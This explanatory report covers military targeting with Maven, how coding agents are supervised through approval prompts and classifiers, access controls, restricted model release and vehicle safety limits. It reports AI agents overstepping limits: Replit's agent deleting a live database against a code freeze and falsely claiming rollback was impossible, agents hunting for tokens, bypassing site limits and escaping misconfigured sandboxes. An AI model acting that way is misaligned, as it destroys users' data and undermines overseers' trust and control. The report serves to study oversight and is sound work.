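Maven is a targeting system built by Palantir. Bloomberg's sources say it included the school among the sites recommended for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. According to Erfan, some of them expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do for Minab.

CNN's sources describe a different failure. They say the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts about outdated intelligence, but officials ignored repeated warnings to verify it again, for the sake of "expediency" (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*). The accounts may concern different tools. If staff received no warning, the software lacked a useful check, but better software might not have helped if they dismissed one.

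Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. These could be valuable, but they need to check the faulty record against another source, such as recent images.

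Anthropic's language model Claude has also worked with Maven. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in this strike. Retired general David Petraeus also believes a person made the final call, but this is his assessment, not a finding of the inquiry.

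None of these reports establishes that AI caused the strike. Staff who worked from the same database without Maven might also have put the school on the target list. A stronger criticism of Maven is that it let the military choose targets faster than people could verify them. Bloomberg's sources say that Maven cut work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

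A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. Commanders may have had longer for each, because staff can prepare targets in advance and work in parallel. If ten teams had split the targets evenly over the full day, each would have had about 14 minutes per target. In that time an officer could probably confirm that the coordinates matched the file and look at a recent image, but could not repeat the intelligence work behind the target.

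Checking Maven's recommendation against the military database would not have exposed the mistake, because both listed the school as a military site. The call screeners in Allegheny County could correct a wrong score because their records were right. At Minab, a reviewer would have needed a source outside the main record, such as a current photograph or the analyst's note from 2019.

Specialists in civilian harm might have looked for such evidence, but none assessed the site before the strike. Erfan reports that the Pentagon had cut its civilian harm teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team from ten people to one.

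*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found that civilian harm increased after Maven was introduced in Somalia, and found no evidence that the system reduced it. This doesn't prove that Maven caused the increase, since the number and type of strikes may also have changed.

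## Can people supervise AI agents by approving their actions?

The user of an AI agent may have to approve dozens of small actions in an afternoon, whereas a commander may approve a target once. Most of the evidence on this kind of supervision comes from coding agents, which write software by editing files and running commands on a developer's computer. A wrong command can delete work or leak a password even if the finished code looks fine, so many coding agents request permission before they act.

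### What the user sees

The language model in a coding agent proposes each command to the harness, the ordinary program around it, which decides whether the command may run. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the harness looks first for a saved rule that forbids the action, then for one that requires a prompt, and then for one that allows it. According to Anthropic, many commands that only read files run without a prompt. For most others, the user sees a short description, such as "Run the test suite", with the exact command below it. She can usually choose among four answers:

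- **Yes** runs the command once.
- **Yes, and don't ask again** also saves a rule, so that similar commands run without a prompt in later sessions on the same project.
- **Yes, and switch to auto mode** leaves later decisions to an automatic classifier, a second model that judges whether an action may run.
- **No** refuses the command. If the user adds a reason, the agent continues with that in mind. Otherwise it usually stops.

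Answering "yes" to an approval prompt allows one action, but "don't ask again" also allows an unknown number of future ones. Broader approvals like this become more attractive as users answer more prompts. Answering many prompts also causes approval fatigue, a loss of attention that can lead people to approve actions without reading the prompts or to turn the prompts off.

### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

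Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares human approval with the classifier. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

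The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and allowed six that they had refused.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The table also shows that these testers would have added little as a second check. They refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

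Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with the length of the session.

### Does a 97% approval rate show inattention?

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click through by reflex, although it accepts that most of the commands are probably safe. The figure alone cannot show inattention, because if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them. High approval rates also occur where boredom is impossible. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automatic reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, approved 99.1% of requests.

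Anthropic reports that users refuse 3% of permission requests but reject 39% of proposed plans. Many of those plan rejections are probably requests for changes, because the button for rejecting a plan is labeled "No, keep planning".

The planted commands are much better evidence, because the right answer was always to refuse. But the testers had no files of their own to lose, and a developer at her own computer would probably take more care. The fall from 17% to 5% is also hard to interpret, because each tester saw only one dangerous command and the early and late figures therefore come from different people. The late group may have included more testers who click quickly, since they get through more prompts. Fatigue probably explains part of the fall, which fits the older vigilance experiments.

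The experiment measured the detection rate but not the false-override rate, which is how often the classifier blocks harmless commands. A classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands, so the detection rate means little on its own.

Anthropic also used a model to grade harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in the work may account for some of the gap. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

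Together, these results suggest that in a long session, a typical user who answers prompts will miss most of the obviously dangerous commands, while this classifier will catch most of them. They do not show that the classifier is better than a specialist who carefully checks a few important changes. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### How the classifier decides

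Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process, which the company has since extended:

1. The harness applies the user's saved rules, but sets aside any that are broad enough to let almost any code run.
2. Actions that only read, and most edits to files inside the project, go ahead without further checks. The user can inspect the edits later.
3. The classifier examines the remaining actions. A fast filter answers only yes or no, and leans towards blocking.
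4. If the filter flags an action, the model considers the same material again, this time reasoning through it before deciding.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of web pages the agent has read. The agent therefore cannot use its explanations to get an action approved, and instructions hidden in a web page do not reach the classifier directly.

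The main test is whether the user authorised the action. Suppose she tells the agent to "clean up old branches" (old parallel versions of the code), and the agent tries to delete the copies on a shared server. The classifier should block this because the request was vague, the deletion is permanent, and she may have meant only the copies on her own computer.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer route. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and the user gets approval prompts again. A single block can also return the decision to the user. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt, and the user decided what to do next.

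Anthropic tested an earlier version on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions. The fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, and the full process blocked 0.4%. The full process missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed something the user had said as consent.

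The miss rate matters more than the rate of wrongly blocked actions, because missing a dangerous action could mean losing a database, while wrongly blocking a safe one usually means the agent has to try again. Real cases are also harder to judge than the experiment's clearly dangerous commands, because they look like reasonable ways to finish the job. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later tested the classifier with artificial attacks, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

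Anthropic calls the change to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. It has still made auto mode the usual starting mode for interactive sessions on all plans, so many users now see routine approval prompts only if they choose to.

### When the prompt hides the danger

Reviewing an approval prompt carefully cannot help if the prompt leaves out what matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. The reports covered 13 coding tools and included 158 incidents of confirmed harm. The rest were demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that had not yet caused damage.

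Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, including some of the same reports, the approval prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action. For example, a prompt might show a short, familiar command that starts a script but not what the script will do to the user's files, so reading the prompt carefully would help little.

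These counts show how approval fails, but not how often. Someone who refuses a dangerous command has no damage to report, so the reports leave out most cases where approval worked. User review was also not the most common cause. The model's own mistakes contributed to 168 reports, and faults in the harness to 218.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) found that missing information limits automatic approvers too. It used pairs of tasks with the same request and command, but the command ran a harmful tool in one task and a harmless tool in the other. Approvers that read only the text blocked both alike. Approvers that received the command's observed effects let less harm through and blocked fewer harmless commands.

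### How developers say they decide

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to describe their own habits generously, so careful reading is probably less common than this.

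The answers also suggest that users save their attention for riskier requests. About 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 56% said they would never give an agent full administrative control. One interviewee complained that approving every step defeats the purpose, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Salerno and colleagues warn that a tool should not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since the user may just be tired or facing a deadline.

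Refusals can be ambiguous as well. One practitioner refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on with the task. The practitioner could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did so more often than the others. This may be because heavy users hear about more incidents, but it suggests that awareness alone will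 not make people read approval prompts.

### Rules that users write in advance

Users could decide once, in advance, what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

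One group decided whether to approve each action. A second group decided only on the ten actions that a model had referred to them, which included all seven excessive ones. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The people who reviewed every action blocked about 60% of the excessive ones, compared with 54% in the group with the model and 40% in the group with rules. The difference between the rules group and the people who reviewed every action was statistically significant, but the difference between the rules and model groups was not significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Because people made the final decision on every excessive action in the model group, the study does not test a classifier working alone.

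The rules did little because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Choosing "never" for private information would have stopped both excessive uses of it without blocking anything necessary, but only 10 of the 35 people in the group did so. Yan could not determine why this group approved so readily, though setting rules may have made them feel protected.

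A 60% detection rate is far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. Participants answered only 18 prompts, which named the recipient or the amount in plain language. The tasks also differed, because an action can be excessive without being dangerous. Of the 34 people who approved every action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and some may have welcomed the help.

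That group also blocked about 6% of the necessary actions. This was worthwhile when seven actions in 18 were excessive. But if an agent overstepped only ten times in 1,000 actions, the group would, at the same rates, stop six of those and block about 58 necessary ones. They would also have to answer 1,000 prompts, and would probably become less alert.

### Asking fewer questions

One alternative is for the user to approve a plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a proposal, and normally cannot edit the source code until the user accepts it. The user decides on the approach once, while the task is fresh in her mind, and can then review each edit or leave the edits to the classifier. But a plan can't include actions that nobody foresaw, such as the attempt to publish an internal report, which arose only when the upload failed.

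Another alternative is to ask users to approve only actions that can't be undone. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a temporary layer. The agent can inspect and reverse the effects of each command, and the user decides at the end whether to keep the result. The agent still needs the user's approval to read a sensitive file, such as one containing a secret key, because a leak can't be undone.

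In 11 tests with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed in the temporary layer, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions.

This approach makes good sense because it uses the person's attention where a mistake would be permanent. In the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues studied, 83% of the harmful operations overwrote or deleted files, and YoloFS can hold back that kind of damage. It cannot recall an email or restore a database on another computer, so sending emails and changing remote databases still need a different check. The user must also read the list of changes at the end, and the tests do not show how well people do this.

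A third arrangement lets the agent work freely inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what its commands can affect. OpenAI says that in Codex the agent needs approval only to act outside the sandbox, and the user can assign those approvals to a reviewer agent. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer agent, which approved 713. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

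The user would otherwise have faced 720 prompts. The reviewer agent also refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far. But testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and it never examines what happens inside the sandbox, so OpenAI does not present it as a guarantee of security.

### Does approving actions make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that, because of how today's agents are designed, "oversight degrades the overseer". The user has her own task to finish while she supervises the agent. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can follow, so she falls back on shortcuts. She also loses practice, like Bainbridge's plant operators.

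They add that this could affect the agents themselves, because developers often use people's reactions to train and evaluate AI systems. If developers count a tired user's approval as a success, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Those would win more approvals and make careful review even less likely.

The evidence for these steps varies. The approval studies support the claim about shortcuts. The colonoscopy studies provide mixed evidence that skills fade, and Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop only as a possibility. Their proposals include grouping related actions into a single review and giving oversight to someone who does not benefit from quick approval.

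The strongest reply is that people do not need to approve every action. If software handles routine permissions better, people can concentrate on the plan, the result and the moments when something looks wrong. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often than less experienced users, but also interrupted the agent more often. This suggests they had changed how they supervised the agent rather than stopped supervising it, although longer tasks may also have given them more reasons to interrupt.

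Mitchell and colleagues accept part of this reply, since they also recommend automatic checks, but they argue that better tools cannot replace expertise. The reply is convincing about prompts, because there is little reason to think that answering 50 of them preserves anyone's skill, but less convincing about the few decisions still left to people. In OpenAI's snapshot, the user had to answer three questions after an agent had taken thousands of actions without her, and no study described here tested how well people answer such questions.

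## How do access controls limit what an AI system can do and who can use it?

Access controls work as well late in a long session as at the start, because software enforces them whether or not anyone is paying attention. An approval prompt, by contrast, works only if someone reads it. Most access controls limit what an AI system can reach, and they follow the rule of least privilege, which gives a person or program only the access its task needs. Other controls limit who may use the system, which matters most when the danger comes from the user.

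### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that it charged her twice. The shop has an agent that reads her payment history and drafts a refund, which an employee then approves or rejects. When the agent asks for her records, six controls apply:

1. The agent proves its identity by signing in to an account of its own, which keeps out unknown programs. If it used an employee's account instead, it could do everything she can, and the shop could not suspend it without locking her out.
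2. An authorisation service checks the request against the rules for that account. The rules let the agent read the payments of a customer with an open ticket, but not pay a refund. Because the service is separate from the model, it stops forbidden actions even if hidden instructions in an email have led the model to attempt them.
3. The service issues a credential, usually a token, which is a string of characters that the database accepts as proof of permission. This token works for one customer's record, only for reading, and only for ten minutes. A thief could not use it to read other records, or to read this one tomorrow.
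4. The agent's code runs in a sandbox that contains only the files for this task. A faulty command cannot damage the shop's other programs, and the agent cannot find passwords stored elsewhere on the computer.
5. A network restriction lets the sandbox connect to the database and the refund system and nothing else. This stops the agent from sending the customer's record to an attacker's website.
6. A log outside the sandbox records which account asked for what, when, and with what result. It blocks nothing at the time, but it helps the shop to find misuse, cancel the token and repair the damage.

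The third and fourth steps matter because agents sometimes look for more access than they were given. In one case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching the computer's settings for other tokens. Another agent uploaded an engineer's token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes such incidents to overeager models rather than attackers.

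Whoever holds a token can usually use it, so organisations need to protect tokens from theft and be able to cancel them before they expire. In September, NIST (2026), the US standards institute, finalised guidelines on how federal agencies and their cloud providers should issue, check and revoke tokens, as Jadhav (2026) describes in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*.

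Authorisation gets harder when an agent works on someone's behalf. Suppose an employee may see only European customers' records, but the agent she uses can see all customers' records. If the service checks only the agent's account, she can ask the agent for records she could not open herself. The service should allow a request only if both the employee and the agent have permission. The same rule should apply when one agent passes work to another, since otherwise an agent could gain access by delegating.

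### Broad access and least privilege compared

The shop could skip most of this work by giving the agent an administrator's login. The agent would draft refunds just as well, but it could do much more damage. Suppose the shop has 200,000 customers, and the agent handles 300 tickets a day with an average payment of $40.

| | Broad access | Least privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Database | Read, change or delete any record | Read the payments of a customer with an open ticket |
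| Refunds | Pay any sum to any account | Save a draft, up to the original payment and to the original card |
| Network | Any address on the internet | The database and the refund system |
| Credential | Permanent | Expires after ten minutes |
| Worst outcome | The agent sends 200,000 records to an attacker, deletes the originals and empties the refund account | In a day, the agent exposes details of up to 300 customers in its drafts and proposes $12,000 in wrong refunds |

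With least privilege, the agent can reach at most 0.15% of customers in a day. If the shop also starts a fresh session for every ticket, so that nothing carries over from earlier ones, a compromised session exposes only one customer.

The shop loses the $12,000 only if its employee approves every wrong draft. Since reviewers often miss errors, the cap on the amount and the fixed destination protect the shop more reliably than her approval does. An attacker can't redirect the money to himself, although a dishonest customer might still persuade the agent to propose a refund the customer isn't owed.

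Because this design depends on an open ticket, an agent that can open tickets itself can give itself access to any customer. A separate system therefore has to create each ticket and confirm which customer it belongs to.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

Replit sells an agent that lets people build software by describing what they want. In July 2025 the agent deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for business software companies. The database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. SaaStr has published its own account of the incident.

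SaaStr had been building an app with an AI agent for nine days and had told it eleven times, in capital letters, to stop changing the code, but the agent kept making changes. When some database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that destroyed the data. It then wrongly told SaaStr that a rollback was impossible. SaaStr's Jason Lemkin recovered the data manually, according to Fortune (2025).

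The warnings failed because nothing enforced them. Zhong and colleagues counted unfollowed instructions as a cause in 56 of their 290 reports of file misuse. In 28 of those, the harness had dropped the instruction from the model's working text to save space in a long session. A better model would not have helped in those 28 cases, because the instruction was no longer in its working text.

Replit's setup also gave the agent far more access than it needed. The app used one database for both testing and live customers, which SaaStr had not realised, so an agent that could change test data could also destroy live customer data. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) traces the deletion to this overly broad access. If the databases had been separate and the agent had held no credential for the live one, the same commands would have destroyed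 only test data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced separate test and live databases within 72 hours. According to the company's current documentation, Replit's agent cannot modify the live database and reads it through a read-only copy. If the agent restructures the test database, the change reaches the live one only when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try them on a copy, and applies them only after the user approves.

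This is a good example of least privilege, because the agent can still investigate a problem in live data but cannot delete the data. However, the protection covers only the live database that Replit manages. Some apps use a database from another company, and the user may have stored its password in the project. SaaStr also noted that the changes did not provide a true code freeze.

Replit's older system had a separate problem. Copying an app also copied its database credentials, so the two apps shared one set of data. Replit shut down these shared databases in June 2026.

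### Unintended actions on real websites

A shop can withhold a database password from its AI agent, but that doesn't stop the agent from submitting forms on public websites, which usually accept them from anyone. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or worked around a restriction to reach data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal impact.

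*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This reliably protects outside websites from a test, but evaluators must now build copies of the sites they want to test on, and a copy may leave out whatever would have caused trouble on the real site. A company whose agent books travel or files forms for customers can't cut off web access, but it can restrict the agent to approved sites or have a person submit the forms it fills in.

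A network restriction may also be missing even though everyone believes it is in place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests that were meant to run offline but had internet access because of a misconfiguration. The easiest protection is to try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox before each run, and to start only if the attempt fails.

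Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a second barrier the company has since added, a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had used, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

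American agencies give similar advice. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices, beginning with technical controls. It advises organisations to verify and strengthen containment after an incident before letting an agent resume work. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but say it may also apply to deployers.

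### Why people set permissions too broadly

Least privilege takes work because someone has to find out what each task needs, write the rules and revise them when the task changes. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network breaks the isolation.

Many AI coding tools leave it to the user to restrict what the agent can do. Zhong and colleagues compared six tools. One had no sandbox, three had one that the user had to turn on, and two turned it on by default but could offer to rerun a failed command outside it. Some sandboxes blocked ordinary work such as running tests, and repeated offers to run commands outside the sandbox pushed users to turn it off. In one reported case, a user disabled delete protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the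 project.

Permissions also tend to grow. Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use and found that 16 let users set boundaries, such as which folders or services an agent may reach. Each time a user chooses "always allow", those boundaries widen, and none of the systems had a principled way to narrow them. Permissions that expire unless someone renews them would help, although users would have to answer more prompts.

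Some access rules are easier to get around than they look. In 77 of the 290 reports, the harness restricted the agent's built-in tools but not equivalent commands, so an agent that could not open a file with a built-in tool could open it with a command. In 52, a filter allowed or blocked commands based on their wording. Blocking the usual delete command, for example, does not stop a short program that deletes the same file. A rule that the operating system applies to the file itself is stronger, because it holds whichever command the agent uses.

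Even perfectly enforced access controls cannot stop an agent from doing harm with the access it needs. A coding agent has to edit files, so it can ruin them, and a sandbox that contains those files does not protect them. More precise permissions can prevent some of this harm. In another case adapted from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have been a colleague's. Limiting the agent to that user's jobs would have protected the colleague's job, but the agent could still have cancelled the wrong one of her own. For the remaining errors, organisations need backups, limits on amounts and human review.

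### NIST's work on agent identity

Companies already have standards for managing the identities of employees and ordinary programs. An agent fits neither category well, because it acts with some independence, often for a particular person, and may need different access from one task to the next.

In the February 2026 concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a project to demonstrate how organisations can apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST (2026) asked for comments on how to identify agents, authorise and audit their actions, and limit prompt injection. It also asked about non-repudiation, meaning proof of who took an action so that they cannot later deny it.

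The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a conference session. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of them and invites further comments on a rolling basis. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the US administration's current term for AI.)

NIST has also begun a series of blog posts on the subject. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* for giving agents a strong identity foundation, and in October Booth (2026) published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. The token guidelines are final, but the agent project is still at the planning and comment stage. A deployer that wants to give its agents separate identities today has to adapt standards written for people and ordinary software.

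### Limiting who can use a model

Least privilege protects a deployer from its own agent, but it does little against a user who wants the system to do harm, such as a criminal who asks a model to break into a company's network. The criminal controls the computer the agent runs on and can give the agent whatever access he likes, so the provider has to limit what he can get from the model.

An identity check lets a provider ban a customer who misuses a model and makes it harder for that customer to return under another name. It doesn't show what a customer intends, and a thief can use a verified customer's account. Many providers would still find it worthwhile, because an attacker who has to steal an identity for each new account can't easily open hundreds.

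Under tiered access, a provider gives different users different versions of a model. The public might get a version that refuses certain requests, while vetted security specialists get one with fewer restrictions. Testers may need an unrestricted version to find out what the model can do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that models on general release, such as Claude Fable 5, have cyber safeguards, and that these were off when a British government institute tested a related model.

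Restricted release keeps a model from the public. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have released models to select partners first. The best-known case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because its hacking ability had increased sharply. Selected organisations received it through the Project Glasswing programme to find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

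### Did restricting Mythos Preview make sense?

The case for restricting access to a powerful model is that defenders may need more time than attackers. An attacker needs only one exploitable weakness, whereas a defender has to find the weakness, write a fix, test it and get users to install it. If both receive the model on the same day, the attacker may be ready first. Giving defenders access a few months earlier lets them repair widely used software before attackers have the same help, which benefits everyone who installs the fixes.

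Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public record on the AI model Mythos in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The jump is a good reason to restrict access, since attackers could use the model to turn known flaws into working attacks. The benefit to defenders is less certain because they most need help finding flaws, though they can still use the model to learn which of their known flaws are serious and fix those first.

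Restricting access is unfair to defenders outside the programme. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software faces the same attackers as a large company, but is less likely to be on a provider's list of partners. Fixes to shared software help them indirectly, but nobody in the programme will examine the hospital's own systems. Anthropic could make access fairer by reserving places for small organisations, although each extra user makes a leak or a stolen account more likely.

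A related objection is that restricting access concentrates power in the provider. The provider decides who gets the advantage, and an organisation it turns away may have nowhere to appeal. The provider can also keep using the model itself. Anthropic reported using Mythos Preview heavily for coding, data generation and other work by agents while the model was unavailable to the public. A company that withholds its best model for safety reasons can thus gain a lead over its customers and competitors. The safety reasons may still be valid, but this is a strong argument for publishing the selection criteria and giving outsiders some say in who qualifies.

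The protection is also brief. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, models on the general trend would have reached the same level by about November 2026, and Anthropic cannot restrict another company's model. Anthropic ended its own head start much sooner, on 9 June, when it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public about two months after restricting Mythos Preview. Two months is enough to fix many individual flaws, but a hospital that updates its equipment twice a year might not have installed any of the fixes by then.

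*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes safeguards that sent some requests to Fable 5 to a weaker model instead. This is fairer than limiting access to a list of partners, because anyone can use the model for most purposes. But the safeguards have to judge a request mainly by its content, and a defender testing her own program may ask for exactly what an attacker would. Blocking such requests denies defenders a useful tool, while allowing them also helps attackers. To avoid both, providers still need some way to check who is asking.

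## How do operational limits work in vehicles and trading?

Some systems can do serious damage with only the access their jobs require. A robotaxi has to control its steering and brakes, and a trading program has to send orders to an exchange. Both act too fast for a person to approve each step, so their operators rely heavily on limits that software enforces.

### Switching to something simpler

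Engineers call the usual design runtime assurance. In one well-known version, the "simplex" design that the computer scientist Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), the system has three parts:

- The main controller does the work. It can be a learned model that nobody is able to verify fully.
- The backup controller does much less, but it is simple enough to test thoroughly. In a car, it might only brake and stay in lane.
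- The monitor checks, many times a second, whether the backup could still keep the system safe if it took over now. If that is about to stop being true, the monitor switches control to the backup.

The switch to a backup has to happen while the backup can still prevent an accident. A car travelling at freeway speed ten metres from a wall hasn't hit anything yet, but no backup can stop it in time.

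The US Air Force has used a similar system in F-16 fighters since 2014. Software predicts the path of an emergency climb and compares it with a map of the terrain. If the pilot has almost no room left to avoid the ground, the software rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. It waits until the last moment because pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would switch off a system that kept interfering.

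Runtime assurance suits AI because engineers don't have to prove that the main controller is correct. They still have to define the safe conditions correctly, give the monitor accurate information, and make sure the backup works in the situations where it takes over.

### Working out a speed limit

A car should be able to stop within the distance it can see. It first covers some ground while the system reacts, then more while it brakes. If v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the braking rate, the stopping distance d is:

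d = vt + v²/(2a)

Suppose the sensors detect obstacles up to 25 m ahead, the system reacts in 0.5 s and the car brakes at 6 m/s². Setting d to 25 gives v² + 6v − 300 = 0, so the car must stay below about 14.6 m/s (52 km/h or 33 mph). At that speed it travels 7.3 m before braking and 17.7 m while braking. At 65 mph it would need a sensor range of about 85 m.

The limit is only as reliable as the numbers used to calculate it. If rain halves the braking rate to 3 m/s², the safe speed falls to 10.8 m/s. A car still travelling at 14.6 m/s would need almost 43 m to stop, 18 m more than its sensors cover. The monitor therefore needs a cautious estimate of tyre grip. It also needs the range at which the sensors reliably detect an obstacle, which may be shorter than the range the manufacturer advertises.

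### Where an automated car may drive

A vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its developer designed it to work, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. A geofence enforces the geographical limits with a boundary on the vehicle's digital map, and the route planner does not plan trips across it.

If a driverless car leaves its domain or develops a fault, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state in which a crash is less likely. This usually means stopping, preferably off the road. A car can pull over on a quiet street, but one that stops in a freeway lane may cause a crash.

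Even pulling over can be the wrong response. In San Francisco in October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. The software mistook the collision for a side impact, so it tried to leave the traffic lane, as it was designed to do, and dragged her about 20 feet.

### What remote staff can do

A self-driving car can also request help from a person when its software can't determine what to do. With remote assistance, someone in an operations centre looks through the car's cameras and answers a question or suggests a path, while the car continues to steer and brake itself. With remote driving, the person controls the car directly. California sets licensing and training requirements for both kinds of staff, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and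 Transit* (2026).

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per assistant, so the assistants can respond to requests but cannot watch every car.

Remote assistants can help a stopped car get past a badly parked lorry, but they cannot prevent a sudden collision. If an assistant needs five seconds to understand the scene, a car at 14.6 m/s travels 73 m in that time, almost three times the distance it can see in the earlier example.

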